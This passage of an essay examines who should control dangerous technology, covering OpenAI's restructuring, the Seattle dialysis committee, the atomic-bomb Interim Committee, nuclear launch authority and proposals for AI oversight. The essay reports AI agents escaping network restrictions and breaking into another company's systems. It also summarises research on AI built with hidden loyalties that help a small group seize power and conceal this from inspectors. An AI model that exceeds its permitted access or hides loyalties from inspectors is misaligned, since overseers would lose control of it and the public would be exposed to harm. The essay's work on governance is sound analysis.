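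The foundation has the substantial power to appoint and remove the company's directors, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, so the foundation's directors would mostly have had to remove themselves. Its stake in the company also gives the foundation a reason to want fast growth, because it would then have more to give away, as Anthropic's founders would under their charity pledge.

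Musk asked the court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman from the leadership. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The judge had said the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe, as Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* reports, but because of the time limits they never had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

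### Why AI raises the stakes

OpenAI's employees had so much power in 2023 because the company could not do without them. Rulers of countries have also depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on strike across Germany, and the coup collapsed within days.

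In 2025 the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group might seize power without persuading many people to help. The builders could make the systems obey one leader, or hide a loyalty to that leader from users and inspectors. A group might also gain an advantage by keeping the most capable systems to itself.

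This is a particular problem for guardian arrangements, because they deliberately give a small group control of the most capable systems. The danger would be smaller if several groups had similar AI, or if the systems refused to help anyone take power illegally. Replacing soldiers and police would also take time, even after AI had replaced many office workers. But a company's staff might lose their power to refuse much earlier, since they do much of their work on computers. A chief executive who defied the board could then ignore a walkout, and so could a board that had itself gone wrong.

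AI could also make a mistake permanent, which is the lock-in that Soares fears. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines lock-in more broadly, as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain plausible for some important feature of the future. It argues that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued the same goals for millions of years. AI systems could preserve the goals exactly by storing copies in many places and correcting errors. Other AI systems could do all the institution's work, so it would not depend on people who want other things. If the institution dominated the world's economy and armies, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from forming.

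The essay also suggests ways to prevent drift. Before a difficult decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of an AI with the original values. It could also ask many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. An extremely cautious institution might ban any philosophical reasoning that could change its values.

These methods would cut the 3% yearly risk in the drift illustration to almost nothing, but they would preserve a bad group as reliably as a good one. If the choosers had a 90% chance of picking well, there would be a 10% risk of permanent misrule. Human dictators, by contrast, eventually die, as Stalin did in 1953 and Mao in 1976, and their successors often change course.

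*AGI and Lock-in* addresses what is possible, not what people are likely to do. It also assumes that engineers will learn to make AI systems reliably follow chosen goals, which they cannot do today. It rightly notes that preserving liberal democracy may require some stability, though a lasting democracy can still correct most of its mistakes.

### Short terms, no shares, outside removal and split powers

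Short terms give guardians less time to drift. In the illustration, a guardian would have an 86% chance of still being reliable after five years. But the Swiss students became more selfish within 15 decisions, so short terms help little if power changes people quickly. They may even do harm if guardians stop caring what others think once they know they must leave. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used Brazil's random audits to compare mayors who could run for re-election with mayors who could not. Those who could run again misused 27% less of the money under their control. A guardian who needs outsiders' approval for a second term might therefore behave better than one limited to a single term, though the result for mayors may not apply to guardians.

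Banning guardians from owning shares removes one obvious temptation. Most members of OpenAI's board had no shares, but this did not save the board, because the staff and investors it depended on had them. A ban also doesn't deal with people who want power more than money. If Altman's testimony is right, Musk's main demand was control. The ban is still worth having, but it should cover more than personal wealth, since a body with no private owners, such as the OpenAI Foundation, can still have a huge financial interest.

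Removal by outsiders is the most direct answer to drift, provided they learn of it in time. Murati's testimony about the internal safety board became public about two and a half years after Altman's dismissal, and only because a rival had sued. Courts can force witnesses to answer but are too slow to stop a release planned for the following week. The attorneys general had more effect because they could bargain before the restructuring took place, and the judge was later reluctant to undo their work. But public officials can also go wrong, and a government that could replace the guardians at will could take the technology for itself. One way to reduce this danger is to let one body dismiss guardians and another appoint their successors.

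Splitting power among several groups works best when none of them can act alone. Suppose three separate bodies must all approve any dangerous use of a technology, and each has a 54% chance of being reliable after 20 years. The chance that all three are unreliable by then is about 9%, compared with 46% for a single body. But there is an 84% chance that at least one is unreliable, and that body could block a use that would save lives. This arrangement suits a weapon that should almost never be used, but it is less suited to a technology such as medical AI, where delay also kills people.

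The split also has to give each group practical control. In 2023, OpenAI's board held the legal power, but the staff had the skills and Microsoft had the computers, so the board could not sustain its decision to fire Sam Altman. Guardians who are supposed to halt a dangerous AI model would need some practical control, such as cryptographic keys that the model needs to run. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that more than one group have access to the most powerful systems, and that outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties.

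### What would settle it

A study that checked a test of character on mayors, judges and police chiefs could also measure how often officials go wrong. If 0.1% of reliable officials went wrong each year, about five in 1,000 would do so within five years. At 3% a year, about 140 would. Governments could also choose at random which officials an outside body could dismiss. A very low failure rate, even among officials who were hard to dismiss, would greatly strengthen the case for guardians. If officials went wrong much more often when nobody outside could dismiss them, critics would have good evidence that removal matters more than selection.

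It is easier to test whether guardians can be removed or can use their own power. A company could agree to let an outside body order it, once a year and without warning, to shut down its best model for a day. Observers would record how long the shutdown took and whether anyone tried to evade the order. A company that failed this test could not credibly claim that outsiders were able to stop it. Passing would be weaker evidence, because staff who comply for a day might still refuse when their shares and their chief executive's job are at stake.

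## When a small group decides who lives and who dies

Two hand-picked groups have held power over life and death because of a new technology, and there is good evidence of how each used it. In the 1960s, seven Seattle residents chose which kidney patients would get a machine that could keep them alive. In 1945, eight officials and scientists advised President Harry Truman to use the atomic bomb on Japan. Neither group was a full guardian arrangement, since the Seattle members controlled only a few machines and Truman could ignore his advisers.

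### The Seattle dialysis committee

A dialysis machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Until 1960 doctors could use it only in short emergencies, because each connection destroyed an artery and a vein. Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, avoided this damage with a U-shaped Teflon tube that stayed in the patient's arm (Sanford, 2010, *What Scribner Wrought*). Patients who would have died within weeks could now live for years if they kept returning for dialysis.

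The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three beds. Each patient needed two nights a week, so the centre could treat ten people at most. Treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, and insurers did not cover it. The centre's founding grant of $250,000 would have paid for fewer than 17 patient-years. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962), whose report in Life magazine made the centre famous, wrote that kidney disease killed about 100,000 Americans a year and that one in 50 of them was a suitable candidate for treatment, which would be about 2,000 people a year.

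A panel of doctors screened candidates first, looking for people between 18 and 45 who had no complications such as diabetes and were emotionally stable enough to bear the treatment. Some of this screening was not medical. The doctors advised against taking children partly because the treatment might terrify them or stunt their growth, and partly because each child accepted could mean turning away a parent.

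The King County Medical Society appointed seven unpaid volunteers to choose among the remaining patients: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The doctors told them there were no guidelines. "We really dumped it on them," one doctor said later. The members kept their names secret and asked not to know the patients' names. They decided to take only residents of Washington State, whose taxes had supported the research, which ruled out their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

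They also listed factors they would consider, including age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential, but did not weight them. Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories, so the wording is approximate. The committee had two places and five candidates, all of whom would die before another centre could take them. One candidate was a housewife whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle. The housewife on the committee pointed out that a chemist and an accountant were the best educated. The surgeon thought a small businessman's church work showed moral strength, and the lawyer answered that it would also help him endure a lingering death.

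The committee chose the businessman, who had three children, and an aircraft worker who had six. Alexander concluded that a man was more likely to be chosen if he had many children and little money left, and if he fell ill when few other men were dying of the same disease.

### Whether the members chose people like themselves

The physician David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier made the best-known attack on the committee in 1968. They accused it of measuring people's worth by a "middle-class suburban value system" and wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They accepted that wide discretion might be justified while dialysis was experimental, but argued that once it worked, patients were owed a fair and open procedure. They thought almost any rule would be better than comparing candidates' social worth case by case.

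The members' comments to Alexander support part of this charge. The labour leader did not care about a man's job or wealth but thought he "ought to have some religion, because that indicates character". The minister favoured parents of young children. An artist with no family or religion would have struggled to win either vote. The lawyer also doubted that a great painting or symphony would weigh more with him than the needs of a woman with six children.

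But the lay members probably excluded fewer people than medical screening and the cost of treatment did. Christopher Blagg, a kidney specialist who later ran the centre, estimates that from 1962 to 1967 the committee considered 80 medically suitable patients and accepted 60, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*. Patients also had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. Sanford describes a 1965 television documentary in which a small town raised the money for a young milkman through pancake breakfasts and bake sales, and a war veteran withdrew his application because he did not want his neighbours' charity.

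Leaving the choice to doctors might not have removed the bias either. According to *Harveian Oration 2025*, Stanley Shaldon, who ran an early dialysis programme in London, later said that the patients best suited to it had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income. Shaldon was thinking of who could cope with the treatment, and some of these things do help. Such a bias is hard for the people making the choice to see, because nearly every middle-class advantage can also be described as a medical one.

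The members did not claim to be wise. The lawyer defended the committee by saying that the rejected patients would have died with or without it. The banker doubted that he had any right to choose, and told himself he was picking subjects for an experiment. Several said they were there to spare doctors from choosing among their own patients, and the surgeon slept better after a committee decision than after deciding about a patient of his own. The state official trusted kind and intelligent people to judge well by instinct, but thought the committee "ought not to go on this way". All it knew about a patient came from the patient's own physician, who wanted the patient accepted, and some physicians wrote better than others.

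Blagg still thinks somebody had to choose. This is true, but it defends having a committee and not the criteria it used.

More machines and money eventually made choosing among patients unnecessary. In 1963 the committee turned down a teenage girl because of her age. Her father was a friend of Albert Babb, an engineering professor already working with Scribner, and Babb's team built a machine she could use at home. *The History of Home Hemodialysis* (Blagg, 1997) reports that by 1970 more than 90% of dialysis patients in Washington State were treating themselves at home, which cost much less. The committee stopped choosing in 1971, when state funds, insurance and donations could pay for every patient doctors referred.

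In October 1972, Congress removed the need to choose patients in the rest of the country by funding treatment, without having found a fairer way to choose. It extended Medicare, the public insurance for older people, to almost everyone with permanent kidney failure. Supporters had lobbied for years, and one patient underwent dialysis in front of a House committee. The final step was a trade. House negotiators had just rejected Senator Russell Long's plan to cover prescription drugs, so he told their chairman, "you gotta give me the kidneys". The programme grew from about 16,000 patients and $229 million in 1974 to 437,000 patients and $23.9 billion in 2007.

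### Points, lotteries and queues

The committee also started a dispute among philosophers about how to choose when there is not enough for everyone. In 1969, Nicholas Rescher defended judgments of social value. Queensborough Community College's *Chapter 16* lists his five criteria: the likelihood that treatment will succeed, life expectancy, family role, potential contribution to society, and past services. In a passage quoted in Braio's *Understanding Triage*, Rescher wrote that society "invests" a scarce resource in one person rather than another and may therefore consider the likely return.

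In a later newspaper article, *Whose Life Should We Save When Technology Is Scarce?*, Rescher proposed a points system that would weigh medical and non-medical factors equally. The patients with the most points would then enter a lottery, because he accepted that any scoring system is imperfect.

The ethicist James Childress argued in 1970 that once doctors had decided who could benefit, chance should determine who was treated. The method could be a lottery or first come, first served, which he considered a natural form of chance. He thought that scoring people by their usefulness reduces them to their social roles, whereas chance gives each an equal opportunity to live. It also lets patients trust their doctors, who no longer have to judge each patient's worth, and a patient who loses a draw has not been told that others deserve to live more. He allowed rare exceptions, such as a president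 during a grave national emergency.

Suppose three patients need the same machine. Ruth is 41, a widow with four children. Helen is 36, a surgeon with a husband and one child. Sam is 28, a labourer with no family, who fell ill before the others and asked first. A committee using Rescher's system gives each patient up to 50 points for medical prospects and up to 50 for family, potential and past services, then draws lots between the top two.

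| Patient | Medical points | Social points | Total | Chance under Rescher's rule | Chance in a lottery | Chance under first come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 33 | 40 | 73 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Helen | 40 | 37 | 77 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Sam | 46 | 14 | 60 | 0% | 33% | 100% |

Sam has the best medical prospects and would be chosen if the committee counted nothing else, but under Rescher's rule he has no chance. The points depend on opinions about what a family or a career is worth, and Sam might reasonably ask who had the right to hold those opinions on his behalf. A lottery would be worse for Ruth's children, who would have a two-in-three chance of losing their only parent, compared with one in two under Rescher's rule. They are certain to lose her under first come, first served, which is fair to Ruth only if her doctor referred her as quickly as Sam's doctor referred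 him.

Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, presents two religious thinkers' answers. The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey wrote that when life is at stake, people should avoid making the choice as far as possible. Rabbi Walter Wurzburger replied that we cannot abdicate this responsibility, and that choosing at random is no more humane.

The lawyer on the Seattle committee asked what it should do if a rich person offered to finance the whole programme in return for a place. The question is awkward for both Rescher and Childress. Rescher's reasoning seems to favour accepting, because the money would save many others, while Childress's lottery would rule it out, even though those people would then die. The other members rejected the idea, although they were otherwise willing to consider a patient's value to society.

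Later guidance on rationing has mostly rejected broad judgments of worth. In 2009, advisers to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, drafted advice on allocating ventilators in a flu pandemic. Sanford reports that they ruled out comparing people's overall value to society, citing the anger over Seattle. They were less sure about a narrower rule giving priority to health workers who could save other patients. Helen might benefit from that rule in a pandemic, but only if there was good evidence she would recover in time to help.

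Childress's case for a lottery is a serious problem for anyone who wants guardians to make such choices, because the people running a lottery need only be honest and outsiders can check the draw. However, someone must still decide who enters, and in Seattle most people probably lost their chance at that stage.

### The Interim Committee and the atomic bomb

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, appointed the Interim Committee in early May 1945 with Truman's approval. He called it interim because he expected Congress to create a permanent body to control atomic energy after the war, and its main task was to plan for that. Stimson chaired it, with the insurance executive George Harrison as his deputy. James Byrnes represented Truman. The other members were Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, William Clayton of the State Department, and the scientific administrators Vannevar Bush, James Conant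 and Karl Compton. The committee had a scientific advisory panel of four physicists who worked on the bomb: J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur.

These were able and experienced men, and Stimson took the moral questions more seriously than most wartime leaders. He had the ancient city of Kyoto removed from the target list. But the committee spent little time on whether to use the bomb. At the 31 May meeting, members discussed a harmless demonstration for about ten minutes over lunch, according to people who were there. The members worried that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move prisoners of war into the area, and that a blast in an empty place would not persuade Japan's military leaders to surrender.

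The next day the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. This is hard to reconcile with its agreement the day before not to concentrate on a civilian area, since the bomb would kill the workers' families.

Some of the scientists who had helped make the bomb disagreed. Seven of them at the University of Chicago, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck and including Szilard, finished a report on 11 June. The Franck report argued that if the United States made a surprise attack, it would lose the world's trust and start an arms race, because other countries would soon build bombs of their own. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. In a covering note, Arthur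 Compton complained that the report did not mention the lives the bomb might save or the warning its use would give the world.

On 16 June the scientific panel answered that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It admitted that scientists were divided and had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. The Interim Committee confirmed its advice on 21 June.

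Bard then changed his mind. In a memorandum of 27 June he proposed warning Japan two or three days before an attack. He thought the Japanese government might be looking for a way to surrender. American envoys could meet its representatives on the China coast, tell them about the bomb and the Soviet Union's position, and offer whatever assurances Truman was willing to give about the emperor. Harrison passed the memorandum to Stimson, but the policy stayed the same.

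Szilard had failed to persuade Byrnes in person three days before the May meeting, so he tried a petition. He and 69 others signed the final version, dated 17 July. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, held it until 1 August. Truman was abroad, and there is no sign that he saw it before the bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

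### What the committee could not hear

Groves complained at the committee's May meeting about scientists "of doubtful discretion and uncertain loyalty". His complaint shows how easily a secret group can treat dissent as a security problem. The war justified keeping the bomb secret from the public, but Franck and Szilard already knew about it, so listening to them would have given nothing away to Japan.

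The dissenters' views were also more mixed than the petition suggests. In July the chemist Farrington Daniels polled 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily, while 46% favored "a military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. Of the rest, 37% preferred a demonstration elsewhere, with or without later use in the war, and 2% wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it. The most popular answer was ambiguous, since a supporter of bombing Hiroshima could have called the bombing a military demonstration. Still, the poll showed a much wider range of opinion than the four physicists on the panel gave the committee.

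The panel also lacked important facts. In 1954 Oppenheimer said, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan." He and his colleagues could judge the physics of a demonstration, but not whether Japan might surrender for other reasons. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Tokyo, had urged Truman in May 1945 to let Japan keep its emperor, but he was not on the committee. Nobody spoke for the people in the target cities. The committee could not have included a Japanese representative in wartime, but it could have asked one of its members to argue against bombing a city.

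The group that gave the advice did not control how others carried it out. At Hiroshima the crew aimed at a bridge in the city center, not at a war plant. Truman had written in his diary on 25 July that the target would be soldiers and sailors, "not women and children". An order issued the same day let the air force drop further bombs as they became ready, so Truman made no separate decision about Nagasaki. The two bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, most of them civilians.

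### Whether an elected body would have decided otherwise

Congress had paid for the bomb without knowing it, apart from a few leaders briefed in 1944. If it had held a secret debate in June 1945, it would probably have approved the attack. In a Gallup poll that August, 85% of Americans approved of it. In a survey for Fortune later that year, nearly 23% wished that the United States had quickly used many more bombs before Japan could surrender. These polls came after the bombing and the end of the war, so they may overstate the support the attack would have had beforehand. But Congress had not tried to stop the firebombing of Tokyo in March, which killed about 100,000 people in one night.

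Elected politicians might have found it harder than unelected officials to offer the concession Grew and Bard had in mind, which was to let the emperor stay. In a Gallup poll published in June 1945, a third of Americans wanted to execute him, and only 7% wanted to leave him alone or use him to help govern Japan. The United States did accept an arrangement that kept him on the throne, but only after both bombs had fallen.

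Historians disagree about how much a different decision could have achieved. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Gar Alperovitz (1995) argues that American leaders had good reason to think Japan would surrender once the Soviet Union entered the war and the emperor's position was safe. He believes they used the bomb largely to gain leverage over the Soviet Union. In *Racing the Enemy*, Tsuyoshi Hasegawa (2005) finds that the Soviet attack of 9 August did more than the bombs to make Japan surrender. If Alperovitz and Hasegawa are right, a body that listened to Bard might have avoided the bombing.

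In *Downfall*, Richard Frank (1999) cites Japanese messages the Americans had intercepted. In July, Japan's ambassador in Moscow suggested surrendering on condition that the imperial house survived, and his foreign minister refused. Japan was also sending many more troops to the island where the Americans planned to land. Sadao Asada, who studied the Japanese sources, concludes that the bombs gave the leaders who wanted peace the shock they needed. On this view, more people might have died if the Americans had waited, including people in China and elsewhere under Japanese occupation.

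Barton Bernstein (1995), in *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered*, takes a position between them. He thinks some combination of alternatives might well have ended the war without an invasion, but American leaders never looked hard for one because they did not want to avoid using the bomb. This fits the ten-minute discussion over lunch better than the idea that the committee carefully weighed every option. It also suggests that replacing the eight appointed men with eight elected ones would have changed little, since almost everyone in power assumed the bomb was meant to be used. Requiring a serious examination of the alternatives might have mattered more than who conducted it.

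### How far the two cases carry over

The Seattle committee chose which patients would be treated, while the Interim Committee helped to authorise killing. The lawyer in Seattle could truthfully say that the patients he rejected would have died anyway, because the same number of machines would have saved the same number of people without a committee. This was not true of the children killed in Hiroshima, although defenders of the bombing argue that a longer war would have killed more children elsewhere. A lottery can settle who gets a machine because each patient has an equal claim to it, but drawing lots between Hiroshima and Kyoto would not have made it fair to bomb either city, since nobody there had a duty to enter the draw. Experience of allocating scarce treatment is therefore poor preparation for deciding whether to use a weapon.

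The two groups also had different information about the people whose fate they were deciding. The Seattle members read about each patient's children and job, which inclined them to favour people with appealing stories. The Interim Committee had only estimates, which can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Arthur Compton recalled that Oppenheimer expected the bomb to kill about 20,000 people, assuming they would take shelter, but at least 70,000 died in Hiroshima.

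Guardians of a dangerous technology would mostly be making decisions about victims they could not name in advance. A release that exposed 100 million people to a one-in-10,000 risk of death, for example, would be expected to kill 10,000 of them. A rejected kidney patient can move an engineer to build a better machine, as Babb did, but people at slight risk seldom have someone like him working to help them, or know that they need help.

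Publishing the criteria also makes a difference. Patients in Seattle did not know how the members weighed a large family against a good education, and they could not appeal. South Africa's Western Cape also has too few dialysis places. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes how the dialysis programme there drew up written guidelines with help from patients, laypeople, ethicists and lawyers. A committee uses medical and social factors to put each patient into one of three priority groups, and patients can have a decision reviewed. The provincial government formally adopted the policy. People can still object to the criteria, but they know what the criteria are, and elected officials have taken responsibility for them.

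### What defenders of guardians can take from each case

Defenders can take some encouragement from Seattle. Seven ordinary people did a grim job conscientiously and without pay, and nobody has shown that they took bribes or favoured friends. They spared doctors from choosing among their own patients. Their failures came mostly from poor information and a lack of agreed rules, and both problems can be reduced without finding better people. A guardian body could publish its criteria before it sees any case, employ its own investigators, and draw lots among candidates who meet the criteria equally well. It should also have a duty to reduce the scarcity that gives it power, since home machines and public money saved far more patients than a wiser committee could have.

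However, these changes would weaken the reason for having guardians, because a body that relies more on published rules, appeals and lotteries has less need for members with unusually good moral judgment.

The Interim Committee is a harder case for defenders, because its members had most of the qualities that someone choosing guardians would look for. Despite their experience and good intentions, they did not question an assumption they all shared. Bard's change of mind helps defenders, since it shows that a member can break with the group even in wartime, but the people who received his memorandum had no duty to reply. A rule could require guardians to answer a written dissent before they act, and to hear anyone with the necessary clearance who asks to speak. Stimson would then have had to respond to Bard, Franck and Szilard before the order of 25 July, and Groves could not have kept the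 petition in his office.

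## Whether anything other than guardians can keep dangerous technology safe

The Interim Committee's failures do not show that anyone else would have done better. People who favour guardians can fairly ask who else should hold a dangerous technology. Public debate gives secrets away, an attack may leave only minutes to decide, and if thousands of people hold a weapon, a single bad person can use it.

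Any alternative to guardians has to act in time, keep the technology secure, judge technical questions competently and correct its mistakes. Most alternatives correct mistakes better than guardians do, but are slower or less secure. They still need a few people whom everyone else has to trust, though these people are usually easier to remove than guardians.

### One elected person with the launch codes

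American voters choose the person who can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president may consult advisers but needs no one's consent. He proves who he is with codes from a card, and officers pass the order to the launch crews, who can fire land-based missiles within minutes. Two crews normally have to turn their keys before a missile will launch, which guards against a rogue officer but not a rogue president. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

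In 2017 the general in charge of American nuclear forces said he would object to an illegal order. That is some protection, but it depends on one unelected officer and doesn't cover an order that is legal but disastrous.

The usual argument for letting one person decide whether to use nuclear weapons is speed. A missile can reach the United States from Russia in about half an hour, and the president might have less than ten minutes to respond. In *The arsenal and the ballot box*, the nuclear-weapons researcher Sterre van Buuren answers that only retaliation is that urgent. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. That is long enough to consult a few legislators or judges who can keep a secret.

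Some retaliation could wait too. Submarines would probably survive an attack and could strike back weeks later, and India plans for a delayed response. But the elected leaders might be dead by then. British submarines carry sealed letters with the prime minister's orders, and France appears to have a plan for passing the decision to an unelected official whose identity is secret. Voters cannot judge the orders or the official because both are secret. A government that wants an elected leader to decide on retaliation therefore needs that leader to decide quickly, without time to consult anyone else.

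Elections also give voters less control over nuclear weapons than they seem to. A candidate who would never launch has to sound willing to, because an enemy who knew the truth might not be deterred. Voters cannot easily check later what a president did, since American nuclear documents stay secret for an average of 57 years.

Van Buuren concludes that control of nuclear weapons cannot be fully democratic. A nuclear war could destroy the courts and elections that would hold a leader to account, and it would harm people all over the world who have no vote in the country that starts it. But she thinks governments could make nuclear policy much more democratic, for instance by sharing decisions about first use and keeping fewer secrets.

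Since 2016, members of Congress have proposed requiring a declaration of war before a president can use nuclear weapons first, but Congress has not passed such a law. Opponents worry about allies who rely on the threat of American first use. Requiring the consent of a few congressional leaders would weaken that threat less than requiring a declaration of war, and those leaders could still stop a president who had misjudged a crisis.

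### Citizens chosen by lot

Dahl wanted to involve the public more directly. He suggested giving an issue to about a thousand citizens chosen at random, who would study it for perhaps a year and then announce their choice. They would complement the elected legislature, not replace it. A panel on whether a country should ever use nuclear weapons first might work like this:

1. Organisers write to tens of thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they draw a thousand who match the population by age, sex, region and education, and pay them for their time.
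2. Supporters and opponents of first use agree on the briefing papers, and each side names its own experts.
3. Members question the experts, discuss the evidence in small groups and ask for more research where they need it.
4. They vote in secret and publish their reasons.
5. The legislature has to accept the result or explain publicly why it will not.

Dahl had good reason to want a large panel. If 55% of the public would favour a proposal after studying it, a random panel of 99 people would have about a 16% chance of voting against it, compared with less than 0.1% for a panel of 999.

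South Korea tried something similar in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had promised to stop building two nuclear reactors but agreed to let a citizens' panel consider the question. In the first survey, 37% of people wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop and the rest were undecided. After about a month of study and a three-day meeting, 59.5% of the 471 panel members wanted to finish them. The government did so, despite the president's promise. But 53% of the panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, so the members had not simply adopted the industry's view.

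A panel can also stop a project. In 2016 South Australia asked a jury of more than 300 people about storing other countries' nuclear waste, and about two-thirds of them opposed it under any circumstances. Many doubted the economic forecasts or did not trust the government to manage the site. The government dropped the plan the following year.

Panels on AI have mostly considered everyday uses. In 2019, two 18-person juries in England spent five days on whether AI systems must be able to explain their decisions. The jurors generally cared more about accuracy than explanations in medical cases, such as diagnosing strokes, but gave explanations more weight in hiring and criminal justice. Ordinary people can evidently weigh a technical trade-off and adapt their answer to the case. It is less clear that they could judge whether a new model might escape its developers' control, which specialists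 also find hard.

Some questions would require secret information. American federal grand juries, which have 16 to 23 members, already hear evidence in secret, but a panel of a thousand people would probably leak it. A few members with security clearances could examine the secret material and report to the rest, who would have to trust them. The organisers also have power, because they word the question and arrange the evidence. Appointing new organisers for each panel and letting both sides object to them would limit this power.

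A panel could not decide anything in ten minutes, but it could set rules in advance for officials to follow in an emergency. A later panel could change those rules.

### Spreading control instead of concentrating it

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann distrust centralised solutions and would rather nobody decided for everyone. They wrote *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) for the Foresight Institute, which also published Phoenix's plan for a nanotechnology body. They argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence, because it is far more capable than any person in it. Nobody designed its goals, but they think it tends to move towards what people want as long as people deal with one another voluntarily. They would strengthen those voluntary dealings instead of building a ruler with chosen values. They also want to spread wealth, because people whose skills AI had made worthless would have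 little bargaining power. They suggest gradually giving people tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space.

One objection to dispersal is that it also spreads the power to do harm. If each of 1,000 laboratories had a one-in-1,000 chance of releasing a deadly virus in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be about 63%. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing Stuxnet, a sophisticated computer virus that less skilled attackers reused once its workings became known.

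Like Nielsen, Peterson and colleagues expect the know-how for building advanced AI to spread whatever anyone does, so they argue that everyone else's computers must be able to withstand attack. They say most of the methods for this have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. One is to give each program access only to the files and devices it needs, so that a hijacked photo editor could damage the photo it had open but could not read your email. These methods are hard to adopt because a multi-trillion-dollar industry already runs on less secure systems. Peterson and colleagues therefore propose developing secure systems alongside the old ones until the new can take over, much as owners reinforce old buildings against earthquakes during other renovations.

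One proposal for biological and nanotechnology weapons is an automated monitoring network that would reveal nothing to anybody unless the evidence met criteria agreed in advance. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, tried a similar approach with ThinThread, which kept data on individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked these protections. This is a problem for the proposal because it suggests that whoever runs such a network can remove the safeguards. An open, decentralised design would at least let outsiders see if the safeguards had been removed.

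Automatic defences can react faster than any committee, but they are not yet secure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing between May and July 2026 got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Defence is harder still in biology, where Peterson and colleagues accept that preventing attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. Spreading technology widely is dangerous where a single successful attack could kill millions, though it is a good plan where defence is easy, as it may become in software.

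### A supervisor who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who could stop the few companies that build the most capable AI. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt it while that can still change the outcome. Someone who can only warn or publish does not have control in this sense.

One proposal would place a supervisor's team inside each AI company, modelled on bank supervision. The team would see what employees see and be paid from a fund that all the companies contributed to. If its warnings failed, it could stop the company from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The company could not dismiss the person with this power.

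They also want each company to publish how long it takes to build a new model and how long outsiders take to check it. Suppose a company builds a model every four months and a full check takes six. After two years it would have built six models, and outsiders would have checked only three. Checking can lag even inside a company. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

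Bank supervision also shows how a veto can fail. Switzerland's regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI company could also withdraw from the agreement when faced with a costly stop, so Rosenbacke and colleagues think the scheme would eventually need to be backed by law. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may gain if companies adopt the idea.

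They don't claim to have solved the problem of who guards the guards, writing, "There is no last checker, only the next one." But their supervisor could do less damage than a guardian, because it could stop things but not order them, and would serve a fixed term. Companies could appeal quickly, and only an independent body could extend an emergency stop. Such a veto does little harm when waiting is safe, but it could do serious harm if a company needed to release a defence against an attack already under way.

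### What AI companies had carried out by December 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic that an employee has, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By 15 October, Anthropic had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covered four evaluators.

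| Company | Evaluator | Task or access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six staff with roughly the access of the company's own risk teams | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, studying whether models undermine human control | OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may interview |
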